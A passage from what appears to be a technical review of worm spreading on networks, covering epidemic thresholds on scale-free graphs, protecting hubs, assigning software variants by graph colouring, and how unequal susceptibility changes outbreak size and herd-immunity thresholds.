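Suppose the hub has 10,000 leaves and the spreading rate is 0.05, five times the threshold of 0.01. While the hub is infected, the worm keeps about 476 leaves infected. If cleaning a machine takes a day on average, these leaves reinfect a cleaned hub after about an hour. The chance that defenders clean all 476 before any of them reinfects the hub is roughly one in 12 billion.

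Survival is much less certain when r/γ is just above 1/√n. Ganesh and colleagues showed that if r/γ is any fixed multiple of 1/√n, the average lifetime still grows only in proportion to ln n. Long survival requires n × (r/γ)² to be large. The infection then almost certainly lasts at least exp(n × (r/γ)²/10) clearing times, a fact Chatterjee and Durrett (2009) used in *Contact processes on random graphs with power law degree distributions*.

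Chatterjee and Durrett proved that the SIS threshold is zero on random networks whose degrees follow a power law with an exponent above 3. The mean-field calculation wrongly gives these networks a positive threshold, because their average squared degree is finite. However low the spreading rate, a large enough network contains many hubs that can each sustain the infection among their own neighbours for a very long time. If the infection around one hub dies out, another hub can restart it, since hubs are a few steps apart. If every host starts out infected, the worm keeps a fixed share of them infected for a time that grows almost exponentially with the size of the network.

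A worm can be impossible to eradicate and still infect very few hosts. For an exponent of 3.5, their bounds imply that at low spreading rates the infected share shrinks at least as fast as the spreading rate to the power of 2.5, and at most about as fast as its fourth power.

### Where the mean-field estimate fails

Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2010), in *Thresholds for epidemic spreading in networks*, brought this result to physicists, most of whom had overlooked it. Every network contains the star formed by its largest hub and that hub's neighbours, so λ1 is at least the square root of the largest degree. On random power-law networks with exponents above 2.5, λ1 is close to that value. For exponents between 2 and 2.5, λ1 is close to E[k²]/E[k], so the mean-field threshold is about right.

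In their simulations with an exponent of 3.5, the mean-field threshold was 0.138. At lower spreading rates, the infection still survived once the largest hub had more than 1/(r/γ)² links, and the number of infected hosts became proportional to the size of the network. *Epidemic thresholds of the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible model on networks* (Ferreira, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras, 2012) compared both estimates with larger simulations. The eigenvalue estimate usually predicted correctly how the threshold changes with network size, but it was often wrong by a constant factor.

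The mean-field estimate can also be too low. *Competing activation mechanisms in epidemics on networks* (2011) reports that 1/λ1 was far above the mean-field threshold, and close to one over the square root of the largest degree, on a map of the separately run networks that make up the Internet. Mean-field theory assumes that hubs often link to other hubs, but the largest hub on this map linked mostly to nodes with few links.

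Physicists still disagreed about what happens between the two estimates. Lee and colleagues argued that the infection lingers around separate hubs and fades very slowly, and that a lasting epidemic needs a higher spreading rate unless the hubs are directly linked. In *Nature of the epidemic threshold for the susceptible-infected-susceptible dynamics in networks* (2013), Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras replied that distant hubs can reinfect each other through chains of ordinary hosts. The chance that the infection gets through a chain falls exponentially with the chain's length, but in most random networks that length grows only with ln N, where N is the number of hosts. The time a hub sustains the infection rises exponentially with its degree. If the largest degree grows faster than ln N, hubs stay infected long enough to reinfect each other, and the threshold goes to zero.

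*Comment on "Nature of the Epidemic Threshold for the Susceptible-Infected-Susceptible Dynamics"* (2013) disputed this, arguing that the stability calculation behind it does not always give the true threshold. Boguñá, Castellano and Pastor-Satorras (2014) defended the claim with further simulations in their *Reply to Lee et al.* Chatterjee and Durrett's proof had already settled the question for random power-law networks in which every host has at least three links. The dispute makes little practical difference to a defender, because an infection that lingers around a few servers for years is a problem whether or not it counts as an epidemic.

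The size of real networks matters more. With an exponent of 4, the largest degree grows as the cube root of the number of hosts, so a network must become a million times larger for the SIS threshold to fall by a factor of ten. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras also pointed out that their result assumes fixed links. If contacts change quickly, a cleaned hub is no longer linked to the neighbours it infected, and for exponents above 3 the mean-field threshold applies again. Links between servers last for months, but people who swap files may change partners every day.

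### Whether cleaned hosts stay patched

In the SIR model, a hub can catch the worm only once. The hub with 10,000 leaves and a spreading rate of 0.05 infects about 476 of them, and the outbreak ends when defenders have cleaned those. If defenders restore the same machines without fixing the flaw, the worm persists almost indefinitely.

*Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* extends the eigenvalue rule to many other epidemic models. Castellano and Pastor-Satorras had tested an earlier version of this claim on the SIR model, using networks with an exponent of 4.5. As they enlarged the network, 1/√(largest degree) fell from 0.112 to 0.057, but the simulated threshold stayed near 0.31, the value predicted by counting onward links.

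For ever larger random networks, the thresholds are therefore as follows:

| Degrees | Cleaned hosts can catch the worm again (SIS) | Cleaned hosts stay patched (SIR) |
|---|---|---|
| All equal | Positive | Positive |
| Power law, exponent above 3 | Zero | Positive |
| Power law, exponent between 2 and 3 | Zero | Zero |

In the middle row, whether there is a threshold depends on how defenders clean machines. A fixed amount of randomly placed diversity can stop a given worm on a network of any size if defenders patch every machine they clean. If they only wipe and restore machines, the amount needed rises towards 100% as the largest hub grows.

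This contrast assumes that each node is a single machine. If a node is a whole organisation, the worm can return even if every cleaned machine stays patched, because other machines there are still vulnerable. *Lecture notes on random matrix theory* (2026) analyses an SIR model of this kind, in which a node could be a town. The threshold again depends on the largest eigenvalue.

### Protecting the hubs

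Protecting the hub of a star reduces λ1 from √n to zero, while protecting half of the leaves reduces it only to √(n/2). In *Immunization of complex networks* (2002), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani simulated protecting hosts at random and protecting the best-connected hosts first, using SIS networks with an average of six links per host and a spreading rate of 0.25. When all hosts had similar degrees, eradicating the infection required protecting about 38.5% of them with either method. On a scale-free network with an exponent of 3, their formula for random protection gives a critical share of about 81% for a million hosts. When they protected the best-connected hosts first, about 16% was enough.

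The advantage can be far greater. In the scale-free network with an exponent of 2.5, a largest degree of 1,000 and links that always transmit, a worm can cause an epidemic if more than 4.3% of hosts are vulnerable, so random protection has to cover about 96% of them. Protecting every host with nine or more links, just 2% of the network, lowers new infections per infected host to 0.96. The same 2% would still be enough with a largest degree of 10,000, because the additional hubs are extremely rare.

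Targeting requires knowing which hosts have the most links. In *Efficient Immunization Strategies for Computer Networks and Populations* (2003), Cohen, Havlin and ben-Avraham proposed picking hosts at random, then picking a random contact of each and protecting that contact. This finds hubs without measuring any degrees, because following a link leads to a hub more often than picking a host at random does. For exponents between 2 and 3, they calculated that protecting about 25% of hosts this way stops an outbreak that random protection could stop only by covering nearly all of them. In *Improving immunization strategies* (2007), Gallos, Liljeros and colleagues put the share at 20–25% and confirmed that direct targeting requires a smaller share.

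Sometimes defenders know only the overall activity of the machines at each site. Tavori and Levy (2024), in *Resilience of Networks to Spreading Computer Viruses*, studied how such defenders should divide a limited number of antivirus licences among several sites. In their SIR model, each additional licence at a site prevents fewer infections than the previous one, so it is better to spread the licences out than to protect a few sites completely. They also found that any delay in deploying the licences increases the number of infections before the outbreak starts to decline, even though a worm tends to infect the heaviest spreaders first and thereby removes them from the outbreak.

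These results assume that protection is permanent, which is reasonable for a patch but not for a different software variant. Suppose an administrator moves the 2% of hosts with nine or more links to a second product and leaves the rest on the first. A worm that attacks the first product now has an R of 0.96 and dies out. A worm that attacks the second product can infect only 2% of hosts, but these are the hubs, and many of their links lead to other hubs, so its R is about 22. To stop that worm too, the administrator would have to divide the hubs at random among at least 23 variants.

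## 2004 to 2020: assigning software variants by graph colouring

An administrator can choose a variant for each host instead of assigning variants at random. This is a form of graph colouring, which gives each node of a graph one of q colours so that few links join nodes of the same colour. Here the colours are software variants with no flaws in common.

A worm with one exploit can cross a link only if both hosts run the variant it attacks. It therefore spreads on a sparser network, with the same hosts but only the links between hosts that run the same variant. The earlier threshold rules apply to this network, using its degrees and its λ1, the eigenvalue that sets the SIS threshold.

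### No two neighbours alike

In a proper colouring, no link joins two hosts with the same variant, so a worm that attacks only one variant cannot spread beyond the hosts where the attacker plants it. Under random mixing, q equally common variants divide R by q, whereas a proper colouring reduces R to zero.

If the most connected host in a network has k links, k + 1 variants are enough to ensure that no two linked hosts run the same one. An administrator can assign variants to the hosts in any order, giving each host one that none of its neighbours has yet. A host's neighbours can rule out at most k variants, so at least one is always free.

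This bound is often far too high. A hub with 10,000 leaves needs only two variants, one for the hub and one for all the leaves, but the bound is 10,001. By the four colour theorem, four variants are enough for any network that can be drawn on a flat surface without crossing links. But if every host is linked to every other, each needs its own variant.

Checking whether two variants are enough is easy. One host gets the first variant, its neighbours get the second, their neighbours get the first, and so on, until either every host has a variant or two neighbours have the same one. For three or more variants, no known method is fast on every network. *Node coloring for dense wireless sensor networks* (2011) proves that a general version of the problem, in which all nodes within h links of one another must differ, is NP-complete for every h, including h = 1, which is ordinary colouring. A fast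 method for any NP-complete problem would also provide fast methods for a large class of other problems that have no known ones. Administrators can usually accept an imperfect answer, however, because a worm can't get far through a few scattered links between hosts with the same variant.

### Too few variants

If each host picks one of q variants at random, about 1/q of all links join hosts with the same variant.

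A host can share its software variant with fewer neighbours if it chooses based on what they run. If it has k neighbours and there are q variants, at least one variant runs on at most k/q neighbours, and the host can switch to that one. With three neighbours and four variants, it can always avoid a match.

When a host switches variants, it may then match a neighbour, which may switch too. The process still has to end if hosts switch only when this reduces their number of same-variant neighbours. Each switch then removes at least one same-variant link from the network's total, so a network with m links settles after at most m switches. Each host with k links then has at most k/q same-variant neighbours. Under random assignment, such a host has k/q same-variant neighbours on average, but some hosts can have many more.

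The result also limits λ1, because λ1 is never larger than the largest degree. If the best-connected host has 12 links and there are four variants, λ1 on the smaller network is at most 3.

The example network has six hosts in two triangles, A–B–C and D–E–F, with one more link between C and D. All six start with variant 1. The last column assumes that every link transmits.

| Assignment | A | B | C | D | E | F | Same-variant links | Most hosts one seed can infect |
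|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| C switches | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| D switches | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Best with two variants | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Three variants | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

After D switches, no host can reduce its own matches further, but another assignment has one fewer same-variant link. The process would have reached that assignment if E had switched before D. Switching therefore leads to a good assignment, but not always to the best one.

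Garcia-Lebron, Myers and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of switching on simulated networks of 1,000 hosts in *Node Diversification in Complex Networks by Decentralized Coloring*. On a random graph averaging 15 links per host, ten variants were enough to remove almost all links between hosts running the same variant. If the ten variants were instead assigned at random and every link transmitted, R would be 1.5, and a worm that took off would infect about 58 of the 100 hosts running its variant. Random assignment would need more than 15 variants to bring R below 1.

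Switching also did much better than random assignment on an e-mail network from a Spanish university, with 1,133 users and 5,451 links. The best-connected user had 71 contacts, so the simple bound is 72 variants, but a handful of variants broke the network into small pieces. Networks divided into two communities were harder to diversify, and the connected groups of same-variant hosts grew larger as more of the links fell inside the communities.

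On a scale-free network with many variants, the results improved when hosts prioritised avoiding matches with well-connected neighbours. Garcia-Lebron and colleagues did not establish whether their procedure always reaches a stable assignment. In their version, a host with a match picks at random among equally good variants, so it may keep switching without any gain. Allowing a host to switch only when the change reduces its matches prevents this.

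### How placement changes the threshold

Fourteen years earlier, in *On achieving software diversity for improved network security using distributed coloring algorithms*, O'Donnell and Sethu (2004) had applied colouring to a network they built from e-mail logs at their university, Drexel. They designed several distributed algorithms to assign the software and examined how well these would withstand an attack on the assignment. A compromised host might, for example, lie about which variant it runs so that its neighbours switch to the one the attacker can exploit. Hybrids of several algorithms tolerated attacks better than any single one. In his doctoral dissertation, *Security through network-wide diversity assignment*, O'Donnell examined the trade-off between this tolerance and the quality of the colouring.

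In their next paper, *Software diversity as a defense against viral propagation*, O'Donnell and Sethu (2005) studied the epidemic threshold on a random graph and a map of the routes between networks on the IPv6 Internet. Assigning variants at random raised the threshold, and assigning them with an algorithm raised it further.

The first result was to be expected, because removing links never increases λ1. How much the threshold rises depends on the network. If all hosts have a similar, large number of links, q random variants divide λ1 by roughly q. They divide it by only about √q around a hub. A hub with 10,000 leaves has a λ1 of √10,000, or 100. With four random variants, about 2,500 leaves run the same variant as the hub, so λ1 falls to about √2,500, or 50. Reducing it to 10 would take about 100 variants. If the hub instead runs one variant and all the leaves run another, no same-variant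 link remains and λ1 is zero.

Even halving λ1 can greatly shorten an infection. At a spreading rate of 0.05, the infection around this hub would survive almost indefinitely in a monoculture, but probably only for months with four random variants. With four variants, the hub keeps about 119 leaves infected instead of 476. Each time defenders clean the hub, they have roughly a one in 330 chance of also cleaning all those leaves before any of them reinfects it.

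The choice of networks limits what the 2005 results show about worms, because scanning worms don't spread along the routes between networks. E-mail logs are a better model, at least for worms that spread by e-mail.

### Sensor networks

Colouring suits wireless sensor networks because one owner installs all the software and each sensor can reach only those within radio range. In *Improving sensor network immunity under worm attacks*, Yang, Zhu and Cao (2008) showed in experiments on Mica2 sensors that a worm could exploit a memory flaw in the sensor software, then developed an algorithm to assign a limited number of software versions to the sensors. Their evidence that the algorithm contains worms comes from analysis and simulations, not from the hardware experiments.

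If the sensors stand on a square grid and each can reach the eight around it, the simple bound gives nine versions, but four are enough for a proper colouring if they repeat in two-by-two blocks. Random assignment would also contain a worm on this grid, though less tightly. A worm can spread without limit only if at least about 41% of the sensors are vulnerable, so three random versions would keep outbreaks local. The formula that counts onward links gives eight because it ignores the short loops that lead back to sensors the worm has already reached.

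Yang and colleagues also studied what happens when sensors miss their planned positions. If a tenth of the sensors on the grid landed at random positions, 19% of links would have at least one misplaced sensor. With four versions, a quarter of those links, or about 5% of all links, would join sensors running the same version, still far below the 25% that random assignment leaves.

### Variants that share flaws

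Different operating systems sometimes share vulnerabilities, so even a proper colouring may allow a worm to spread between neighbouring hosts. If variants 1 and 2 in the six-host example share a flaw, a worm that exploits it can pass between A and B and between D and E. The three-variant assignment then protects no better than the best two-variant assignment.

Temizkan, Park and Saydam (2017), in *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security*, included such shared flaws in an optimisation model. They looked for the distribution of software that best protects a network and tested their strategies with an SIS simulation, from which they calculated the epidemic threshold. A simple way to extend the switching rule is to give each pair of variants a similarity between 0 and 1 and weight each link by the similarity of the variants on its two hosts. Each host then picks the variant that gives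 its links the lowest total weight. The process still ends, because every switch reduces the total weight of all links and there are only finitely many assignments.

Most hosts run more than one program. *Improving ICS Cyber Resilience through Optimal Diversification of Network Resources* (2018) assigns a product to each service on each host in an industrial control system. In one of its examples, the designer has three browsers and three databases to distribute over six hosts. A database worm can still spread between neighbours that run different browsers but the same database, so each service needs its own colouring. The model also lets the designer rule out combinations of products that don't work together.

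### Random variants and protected hubs

Careful placement is less important when there are many automatically generated variants. Hole's *Anti-fragility to Malware Spreading* models app stores that give each device a randomly chosen variant. In the model, a worm immediately infects every neighbour that runs the same variant. Devices replace their software from time to time, and more often if they detect an infection. Replacement removes the worm and installs a new random variant.

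Let o be the chance that a new outbreak starts in a given time step, c the chance that an infected device replaces its software in that step, N the number of devices and k their average degree. If k is smaller than q, an outbreak infects its first device and about k/q neighbours. The infected share at which new infections balance replacements is therefore

o × (1 + k/q) / (c × N)

Hole simulated 5,000 devices with 20 variants and a new outbreak every 100 steps on average. The infected share was between 0.26% and 0.30%, depending on the average degree. The formula gave 0.25% to 0.28%, probably lower because it leaves out infections beyond the first neighbours.

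These low figures depend heavily on detection, which was 100 times as likely to trigger a replacement as the regular updates were. Without detection, the formula gives an infected share of about 25%, which conflicts with its assumption that few devices are infected. Software diversity kept each outbreak small, but outbreaks would have accumulated if infected devices had not been cleared. Larger populations need less frequent updates if the number of outbreaks stays the same. For 100 million devices and a new outbreak every 100 seconds, Hole calculated that replacing the software every 116 days would hold the infected share at 0.1%, or 100,000 devices, without any detection.

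Hubs disrupt this arrangement because, even with 20 variants, a hub with 1,000 neighbours runs the same variant as about 50 of them. Changing the hub's variant at random doesn't help, because it then matches a different 50 and can catch any worm spreading among them. Bringing the hub's average number of matches below one would take more than 1,000 variants. Hole therefore proposed making hubs resistant by removing unnecessary programs, patching constantly and using firewalls.

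### Changing the links instead

Zhang, Cho and colleagues (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Resilient Networks*, changed the links between hosts rather than their software. Their method cuts every link between hosts with the same software package. It then either adds links between hosts that would pose little risk to each other or cuts more of the risky ones, while trying to keep the uninfected hosts connected. They compared it with simple colouring, in which each host switches to the package that is least common among its neighbours. In simulations on networks of about 1,000 hosts, simple colouring left about as many hosts compromised as no defence did.

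Colouring was unlikely to work well in this test, because the attackers were not limited to one exploit. An infected host could also infect a neighbour running a different package, with a probability of 12% to 48% depending on the package, and could then exploit that package too. In the network based on e-mail at the energy company Enron, hosts had 16 neighbours on average. Even at 12%, an infected host would infect nearly two of them in a single round, so R would be above 1 under a proper colouring. The attackers also started with a large share of the hosts, 10% to 30%.

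Some of the benefit of rewiring came from having fewer links. On the densest network, based on Facebook data, the best version of the method cut 60% of the links that remained after the first step. When it added as many links as it cut, it ranked below no defence. On the Enron network, it still ranked above no defence when it added as many links as it cut, so the choice of links mattered there as well as their number.

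### Where placement stops helping

When every host can contact every other, the placement of variants does not matter. In an office of 100 machines with five equally common variants, each machine shares its variant with 19 others under any assignment. Placement also does not improve on the 1/q reduction for a worm that scans the whole Internet at random. It matters for worms that scan nearby addresses more often, as in the earlier example of organisations with one, two or five variants.

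A colouring also fits only one contact network. Suppose a network has a proper colouring with four variants. If hosts replace a fifth of their links with random new ones, 5% of links will join hosts running the same variant. If all the links change, the share rises to 25%, the same as for random assignment. An assignment based on e-mail contacts may do no better than a random one against a worm that spreads through shared folders. Defenders can recolour the network as it changes, but *Diversity-By-Design for Dependable and Secure Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020), a survey, warns that repeated recolouring may require a lot of costly reconfiguration.

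A worm with several exploits weakens a careful assignment more than a random one. The table shows how many of its 12 neighbours an infected host could infect when there are four equally common variants. In the proper colouring, the neighbours divide evenly among the three variants that the host does not run.

| Exploits the worm carries | Random assignment | Proper colouring |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0 |
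| 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 4 | 12 | 12 |

When a worm carries both exploits, the proper colouring loses most of its advantage. For the hub whose leaves all run the other variant, λ1 rises from zero back to 100.

The switching rule needs no central planner, so owners could in principle follow it on their own. The same survey mentions work by Huang and colleagues that treats the assignment as a game. But owners also benefit from running the same software as their contacts. Suppose each neighbour with the same variant gives an owner a benefit b and adds c to the expected damage from worms. If c is larger, owners choose the variant least common among their neighbours, and the number of same-variant links falls. If b is larger, they choose the most common one, and the same process moves the network towards a monoculture.

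There seems to be no published case of an organisation assigning its software by colouring to stop worms, or of a test against a real outbreak. One likely reason is that colouring is most useful for an intermediate number of variants. With only two or three products, many links in a well-connected network still join machines running the same variant. With the thousands of variants that automatic diversity can generate, random assignment is usually good enough, except around the largest hubs.

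*Simpler and More General Distributed Coloring Based on Simple List Defective Coloring* (Fuchs and Kuhn, 2024) studies colourings in which each node has its own list of permitted colours and a limit, for each colour, on how many neighbours may share it. The paper is about graphs in general, but the lists could represent machines that can run only some products. If a host with k neighbours can run only two of ten variants, the switching rule guarantees that at most k/2 neighbours run the same variant as the host, compared with k/10 if it could run all ten.

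## 2020 to 2024: hosts that differ in susceptibility

So far in this report, a host has been either vulnerable to an attack or immune to it, which epidemiologists call all-or-nothing resistance. Leaky resistance, by contrast, only lowers the chance of infection at each exposure. A host has all-or-nothing resistance to an exploit if it runs a different product from the one the exploit targets. Address-space randomisation is leaky if a program restarts after crashing, because the attacker can keep guessing memory addresses.

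If each exposure infects a host with probability p, independently of the others, then n exposures infect it with probability

1 − (1 − p)^n

If each exposure has a 10% chance of infecting any given host, ten exposures per host infect 65% of hosts and fifty infect 99.5%. If instead 10% of hosts are fully vulnerable and the rest are immune, the infected share stays at 10% however often the attacker tries. Attacking every host once gives a 10% success rate in both cases, so distinguishing them requires repeated attacks on the same hosts. This also applies when the hosts are AI agents.

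### The same threshold, a different outbreak

Suppose a share c of hosts has protection with an efficacy of E. All-or-nothing protection works completely on a fraction E of these hosts and fails on the others, while leaky protection lowers the chance of infection per exposure by a fraction E on all of them. At the start of an outbreak hardly any host has met the worm twice, so both kinds of protection give

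R = (1 − c × E) × R0

The share of hosts that needs protection is therefore (1 − 1/R0) / E. Britton, Ball and Trapman (2020) give this formula for imperfect vaccines in *A mathematical model reveals the influence of population heterogeneity on herd immunity*. With an R0 of 4 and an efficacy E of 60%, the share is 125%, so protecting every host would not be enough.

Above the threshold, the two kinds of protection lead to different outcomes. Let Z be the share of all hosts that the worm ever infects. An average host then meets it R0 × Z times during the outbreak. For leaky protection, *Quantifying indirect and direct vaccination effects arising in the SIR model* gives the final-size equation

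Z = (1 − c) × (1 − exp(−R0 × Z)) + c × (1 − exp(−(1 − E) × R0 × Z))

The first term counts infected hosts without protection, and the second counts those with it. For all-or-nothing protection, the equation is Z = (1 − c × E) × (1 − exp(−R0 × Z)).

*Vaccine failure mode determines population-level impact of vaccination campaigns during epidemics* compares leaky and all-or-nothing vaccines for an R0 of 2.5, with half the population vaccinated and an efficacy of 60%. Both slow the early epidemic about equally, but 63% of people eventually catch the disease with the leaky vaccine, compared with 50% with the all-or-nothing one. By the equations, 47% of vaccinated people catch it if the vaccine is leaky and 29% if it is all-or-nothing.

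The gap widens when every host is leaky. Both columns of the table assume the same average success rate for an attack. In one column, the attack always works on that share of hosts, while in the other it works on that share of attempts against any host.

| R0 | Average success rate | R | Ever infected, all-or-nothing | Ever infected, leaky |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 30% | 1.2 | 9% | 31% |
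| 4 | 50% | 2 | 40% | 80% |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 10% | practically 100% |

The last row matters most for fast worms, because leaky resistance does not cap the damage as software variants without shared flaws do.

### Why an epidemic can stop early

Leaky resistance can also vary from host to host. Researchers developed the mathematics of this case quickly during the COVID-19 pandemic, when governments wanted to know how many people would have to be infected to reach herd immunity. The simple formula, 1 − 1/R0, gave 60% of the population for an R0 of 2.5. Gabriela Gomes and colleagues argued that the true figure was much lower, because the virus infects the most susceptible people first and those who remain are harder to infect.

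Montalbán, Corder and Gomes (2020), in *Herd immunity under individual variation and reinfection*, derive the formula behind this argument. Let x be a person's susceptibility relative to the average, and let m be the number of exposures an average person has had so far. A person with susceptibility x has escaped infection with probability exp(−x × m), so highly susceptible people disappear fastest from the uninfected group. The coefficient of variation, CV, is the standard deviation of susceptibility divided by its mean. If susceptibility follows a gamma distribution, a common family of skewed curves, and a share S of the population is still uninfected, then

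R = R0 × S^(1 + CV²)

Setting R = 1 gives the share that has been infected when the epidemic starts to decline:

1 − (1/R0)^(1/(1 + CV²))

With an R0 of 3, the herd immunity threshold is 67% if everyone is equally susceptible and 42% if the coefficient of variation in susceptibility is 1. In the second case, 58% of people are still uninfected at the threshold, and their average susceptibility has dropped to 58% of its original value. Multiplying the two gives about one third, which brings R down from 3 to 1.

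If people differ in their number of contacts instead, 2 × CV² replaces CV² in the formula, and the threshold drops to 31%. Someone with many contacts is both more likely to catch the disease and more likely to pass it on, so each early infection reduces future spread more.

The result depends heavily on CV. *Power-law population heterogeneity governs epidemic waves* reports a threshold of about 8% for an R0 of 2.5 under extreme variation, and the formula gives the same figure for a CV of 3.2. Low estimates entered the political argument, with *COVID-19*, an opinion article against lockdowns, citing thresholds of 10% to 25%. Yet Carlsson, Wittsten and Söderberg-Nauclér (2023), in *A note on variable susceptibility, the herd-immunity threshold and modeling*, consider the effect of variable susceptibility almost impossible to measure. They show that, in a model, it is equivalent to complete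 immunity in some fraction of the population. Case numbers may therefore not be enough to tell whether people vary in susceptibility or some were immune from the beginning.

Britton and colleagues assumed smaller differences between people. They divided a population into six age groups with contact rates from a survey. In each group, half the people had normal social activity, a quarter had half as many contacts and a quarter had twice as many. At an R0 of 2.5, the threshold fell from 60% to 43%. Differences in activity alone lowered it to 46%, and differences in age alone lowered it to 56%. By the time the population reached the threshold, 72% of the most active people aged 20 to 39 had caught the disease, but only 15% of the least active people over 60.

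The formula for unequal contacts also gives 46% for these activity levels, even though three fixed levels are not a gamma distribution. The calculation is therefore fairly robust, but Britton and colleagues chose the activity levels arbitrarily and described the 43% as an illustration rather than a best estimate.

### Whether the suppression lasts

The formula assumes that the people most exposed today will still be the most exposed next year. Tkachenko, Maslov and colleagues (2021), in *Time-dependent heterogeneity leads to transient suppression of the COVID-19 epidemic*, objected that much of the variation is temporary. Someone who goes to many parties one month may stay home the next. A fast epidemic infects the people who are active at the time and then declines, but it can start again as others become more active.

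They used hospital and death data from New York and Chicago to estimate how R fell as infections accumulated in the first wave of 2020. The exponent in R = R0 × S^(exponent) was between 4 and 5, but they estimated that lasting differences between people account for an exponent of only about 2. For an R0 of 2.5, an exponent of 4 gives a threshold of 20%, while an exponent of 2 gives 37%. They concluded that New York had probably reached the temporary threshold but not the lasting one, and that the Gomes group had assumed too much variation.

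In one of their simulations, people had the same long-run average activity but changed their contacts over about 150 days. The epidemic returned in a second and a third wave, until the total share infected was close to the simple threshold of 60%. In reality, second waves reached both cities in late autumn 2020.

The second waves fit the objection but don't prove it, because people also changed their behaviour as restrictions came and went, which affects R in the same way as a change in immunity. Tkachenko and colleagues estimated the exponent while stay-at-home orders were in force. Correcting for people's movements lowered their estimate only from about 4.5 to 4.1, but movement data do not capture masks or other precautions.

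### Resistance that defenders assign

The lower thresholds in this debate arise because infection tends to reach the most susceptible hosts first. A defender who assigns software variants at random does not target those hosts. If a random share c of hosts becomes resistant, the rest are as susceptible on average as before, and R falls only to (1 − c) × R0. Montalbán and colleagues state that the simple threshold, 1 − 1/R0, still applies to random vaccination, however much people vary.

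Suppose a worm has an R0 of 3 and susceptibility varies with a CV of 1. A defender who misapplies the Gomes formula might give 42% of hosts a resistant variant at random and expect herd immunity. R would still be 1.7, and a worm that took off would infect 42% of the remaining hosts, or 24% of all hosts. Random assignment would have to cover 67% of hosts to prevent an outbreak. Infection could bring the network to the lower threshold of 42%, but only after the worm had compromised 42% of the machines.

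Unequal susceptibility makes outbreaks smaller. With no resistant variants, this worm would infect 67% of hosts, compared with 94% if all hosts were equally susceptible. But it would start to spread just as easily.

The lower thresholds also require that infected hosts become resistant afterwards. Montalbán and colleagues use σ for the ratio of a host's susceptibility after recovery to its susceptibility before infection. In their model, herd immunity is possible only if σ is below 1/R0. With an R0 of 3 and a CV of 1, raising σ from 0 to 0.2 raises the threshold from 42% to 59%, and herd immunity is impossible once σ reaches one third. The SIS model corresponds to a σ of 1.

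The total number of infections also depends on whether immunity from infection is leaky or all-or-nothing. In *Final-Size Solutions for SIRI Models with Vaccination*, recovered people retain 40% of their susceptibility on average. If this immunity is leaky, the total, counting repeat infections, grows without limit as R0 approaches 2.5, but it stays finite for any R0 if the immunity is all-or-nothing. Immunity among machines would be all-or-nothing if owners patched 60% of the cleaned ones and left the rest unpatched.

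In *On the Malware Front*, Kooij and van der Molen (2012) studied an SIS model, in which hosts can be reinfected freely. They divided the hosts into groups that differ in how easily they catch malware and how fast their owners remove it, and calculated an R for each group as if it made up the whole population. The malware persists if the average of these values, weighted by group size, is above 1. In one example, 80% of hosts have an R of 0.5, so malware would die out among them alone, but nobody ever cleans the other 20%. Those neglected machines stay infected and keep 13% of the well-protected ones infected. Because the most susceptible hosts never leave the outbreak, their early infection does not protect the others.

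### The next-generation matrix

When groups differ in both susceptibility and contacts, a single average can be misleading, so epidemiologists instead use a next-generation matrix, a table with one row and one column per group. The entry in row i and column j is the number of hosts in group i that one infected host in group j infects. Multiplying this matrix by a list of the number of infected hosts in each group gives the next generation of infections, and R is the matrix's largest eigenvalue.

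Each entry in Britton and colleagues' matrix is the contact rate between two age groups multiplied by the activity of the infected person, the activity of the person contacted and the contacted group's share of the population. For a worm that exploits one flaw, the row of any group with all-or-nothing resistance contains only zeros. If the remaining hosts are all alike and mix at random, R is v × R0, as before.

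Suppose 90% of hosts have a tenth of the normal susceptibility and the other 10% have normal susceptibility, with an R0 of 4 if all were normal. If everyone has the same number of contacts, an infected host makes 0.4 effective contacts with the susceptible group and 3.6 with the resistant group, of which a tenth succeed. Now suppose the susceptible hosts have ten times as many contacts as the others. They both make and receive more contacts, and the entries change:

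| Infections caused in | By one susceptible host | By one resistant host |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible group, equal contacts | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Resistant group, equal contacts | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| Susceptible group, ten times the contacts | 3.67 | 0.37 |
| Resistant group, ten times the contacts | 0.33 | 0.03 |

Under random mixing, the largest eigenvalue, R, is the sum of the entries for infections that stay within a group. With equal contacts, R is 0.40 + 0.36 = 0.76, or 19% of R0, and the worm dies out. With unequal contacts, R is 3.67 + 0.03 = 3.70, or 93% of R0. In that case, the resistance of nine hosts in ten has little effect on R, because the worm spreads mainly among the other tenth.

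The same result follows from a formula. If s is a host's relative susceptibility and k its number of contacts, then

R = R0 × E[s × k²] / E[k²]

where E again means the average over all hosts. Squaring the contacts gives the busiest hosts most of the weight. If they have the resistance instead and the other 90% have normal susceptibility, R falls to 17% of R0. Protecting the right 10% of hosts therefore does slightly more than protecting a random 90% equally well.

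R describes only the start of the outbreak. In the case where R is 3.70, the final-size equations predict that the worm will infect about 98% of the susceptible group but only 4% of the resistant group, or 13% of all hosts. This may still be serious, since machines with many contacts are often servers that the others depend on.

The simple sum works only if every host spreads its contacts over the groups in the same proportions. The worm that alternates between browsers and servers doesn't meet this condition. Its matrix has zeros for infections within a group, and R per step is the square root of the growth over a round trip from one group to the other and back. A matrix with one group per organisation can also describe machines that mostly contact others in their own organisation.

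### Dividing antivirus licences between sites

In 2024, Tavori and Levy applied the COVID-19 results to computers in a study of antivirus licences. In their model, each host has an infectiousness and a susceptibility, and the chance that one host infects another is the first host's infectiousness times the second's susceptibility. More susceptible hosts in the model are, on average, at least as infectious as less susceptible ones, which is plausible if both traits depend on how much a machine communicates.

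The operator who divides the licences knows only how these two traits are distributed at each site and installs licences at random within the site, so protecting half of a site's hosts halves R. Tavori and Levy measure success by the number of hosts infected before R falls to 1.

The algorithm assigns licences one at a time, each to the site where one more would prevent the most infections. Because returns diminish at every site, an early choice never has to be reversed, and the final allocation is optimal.

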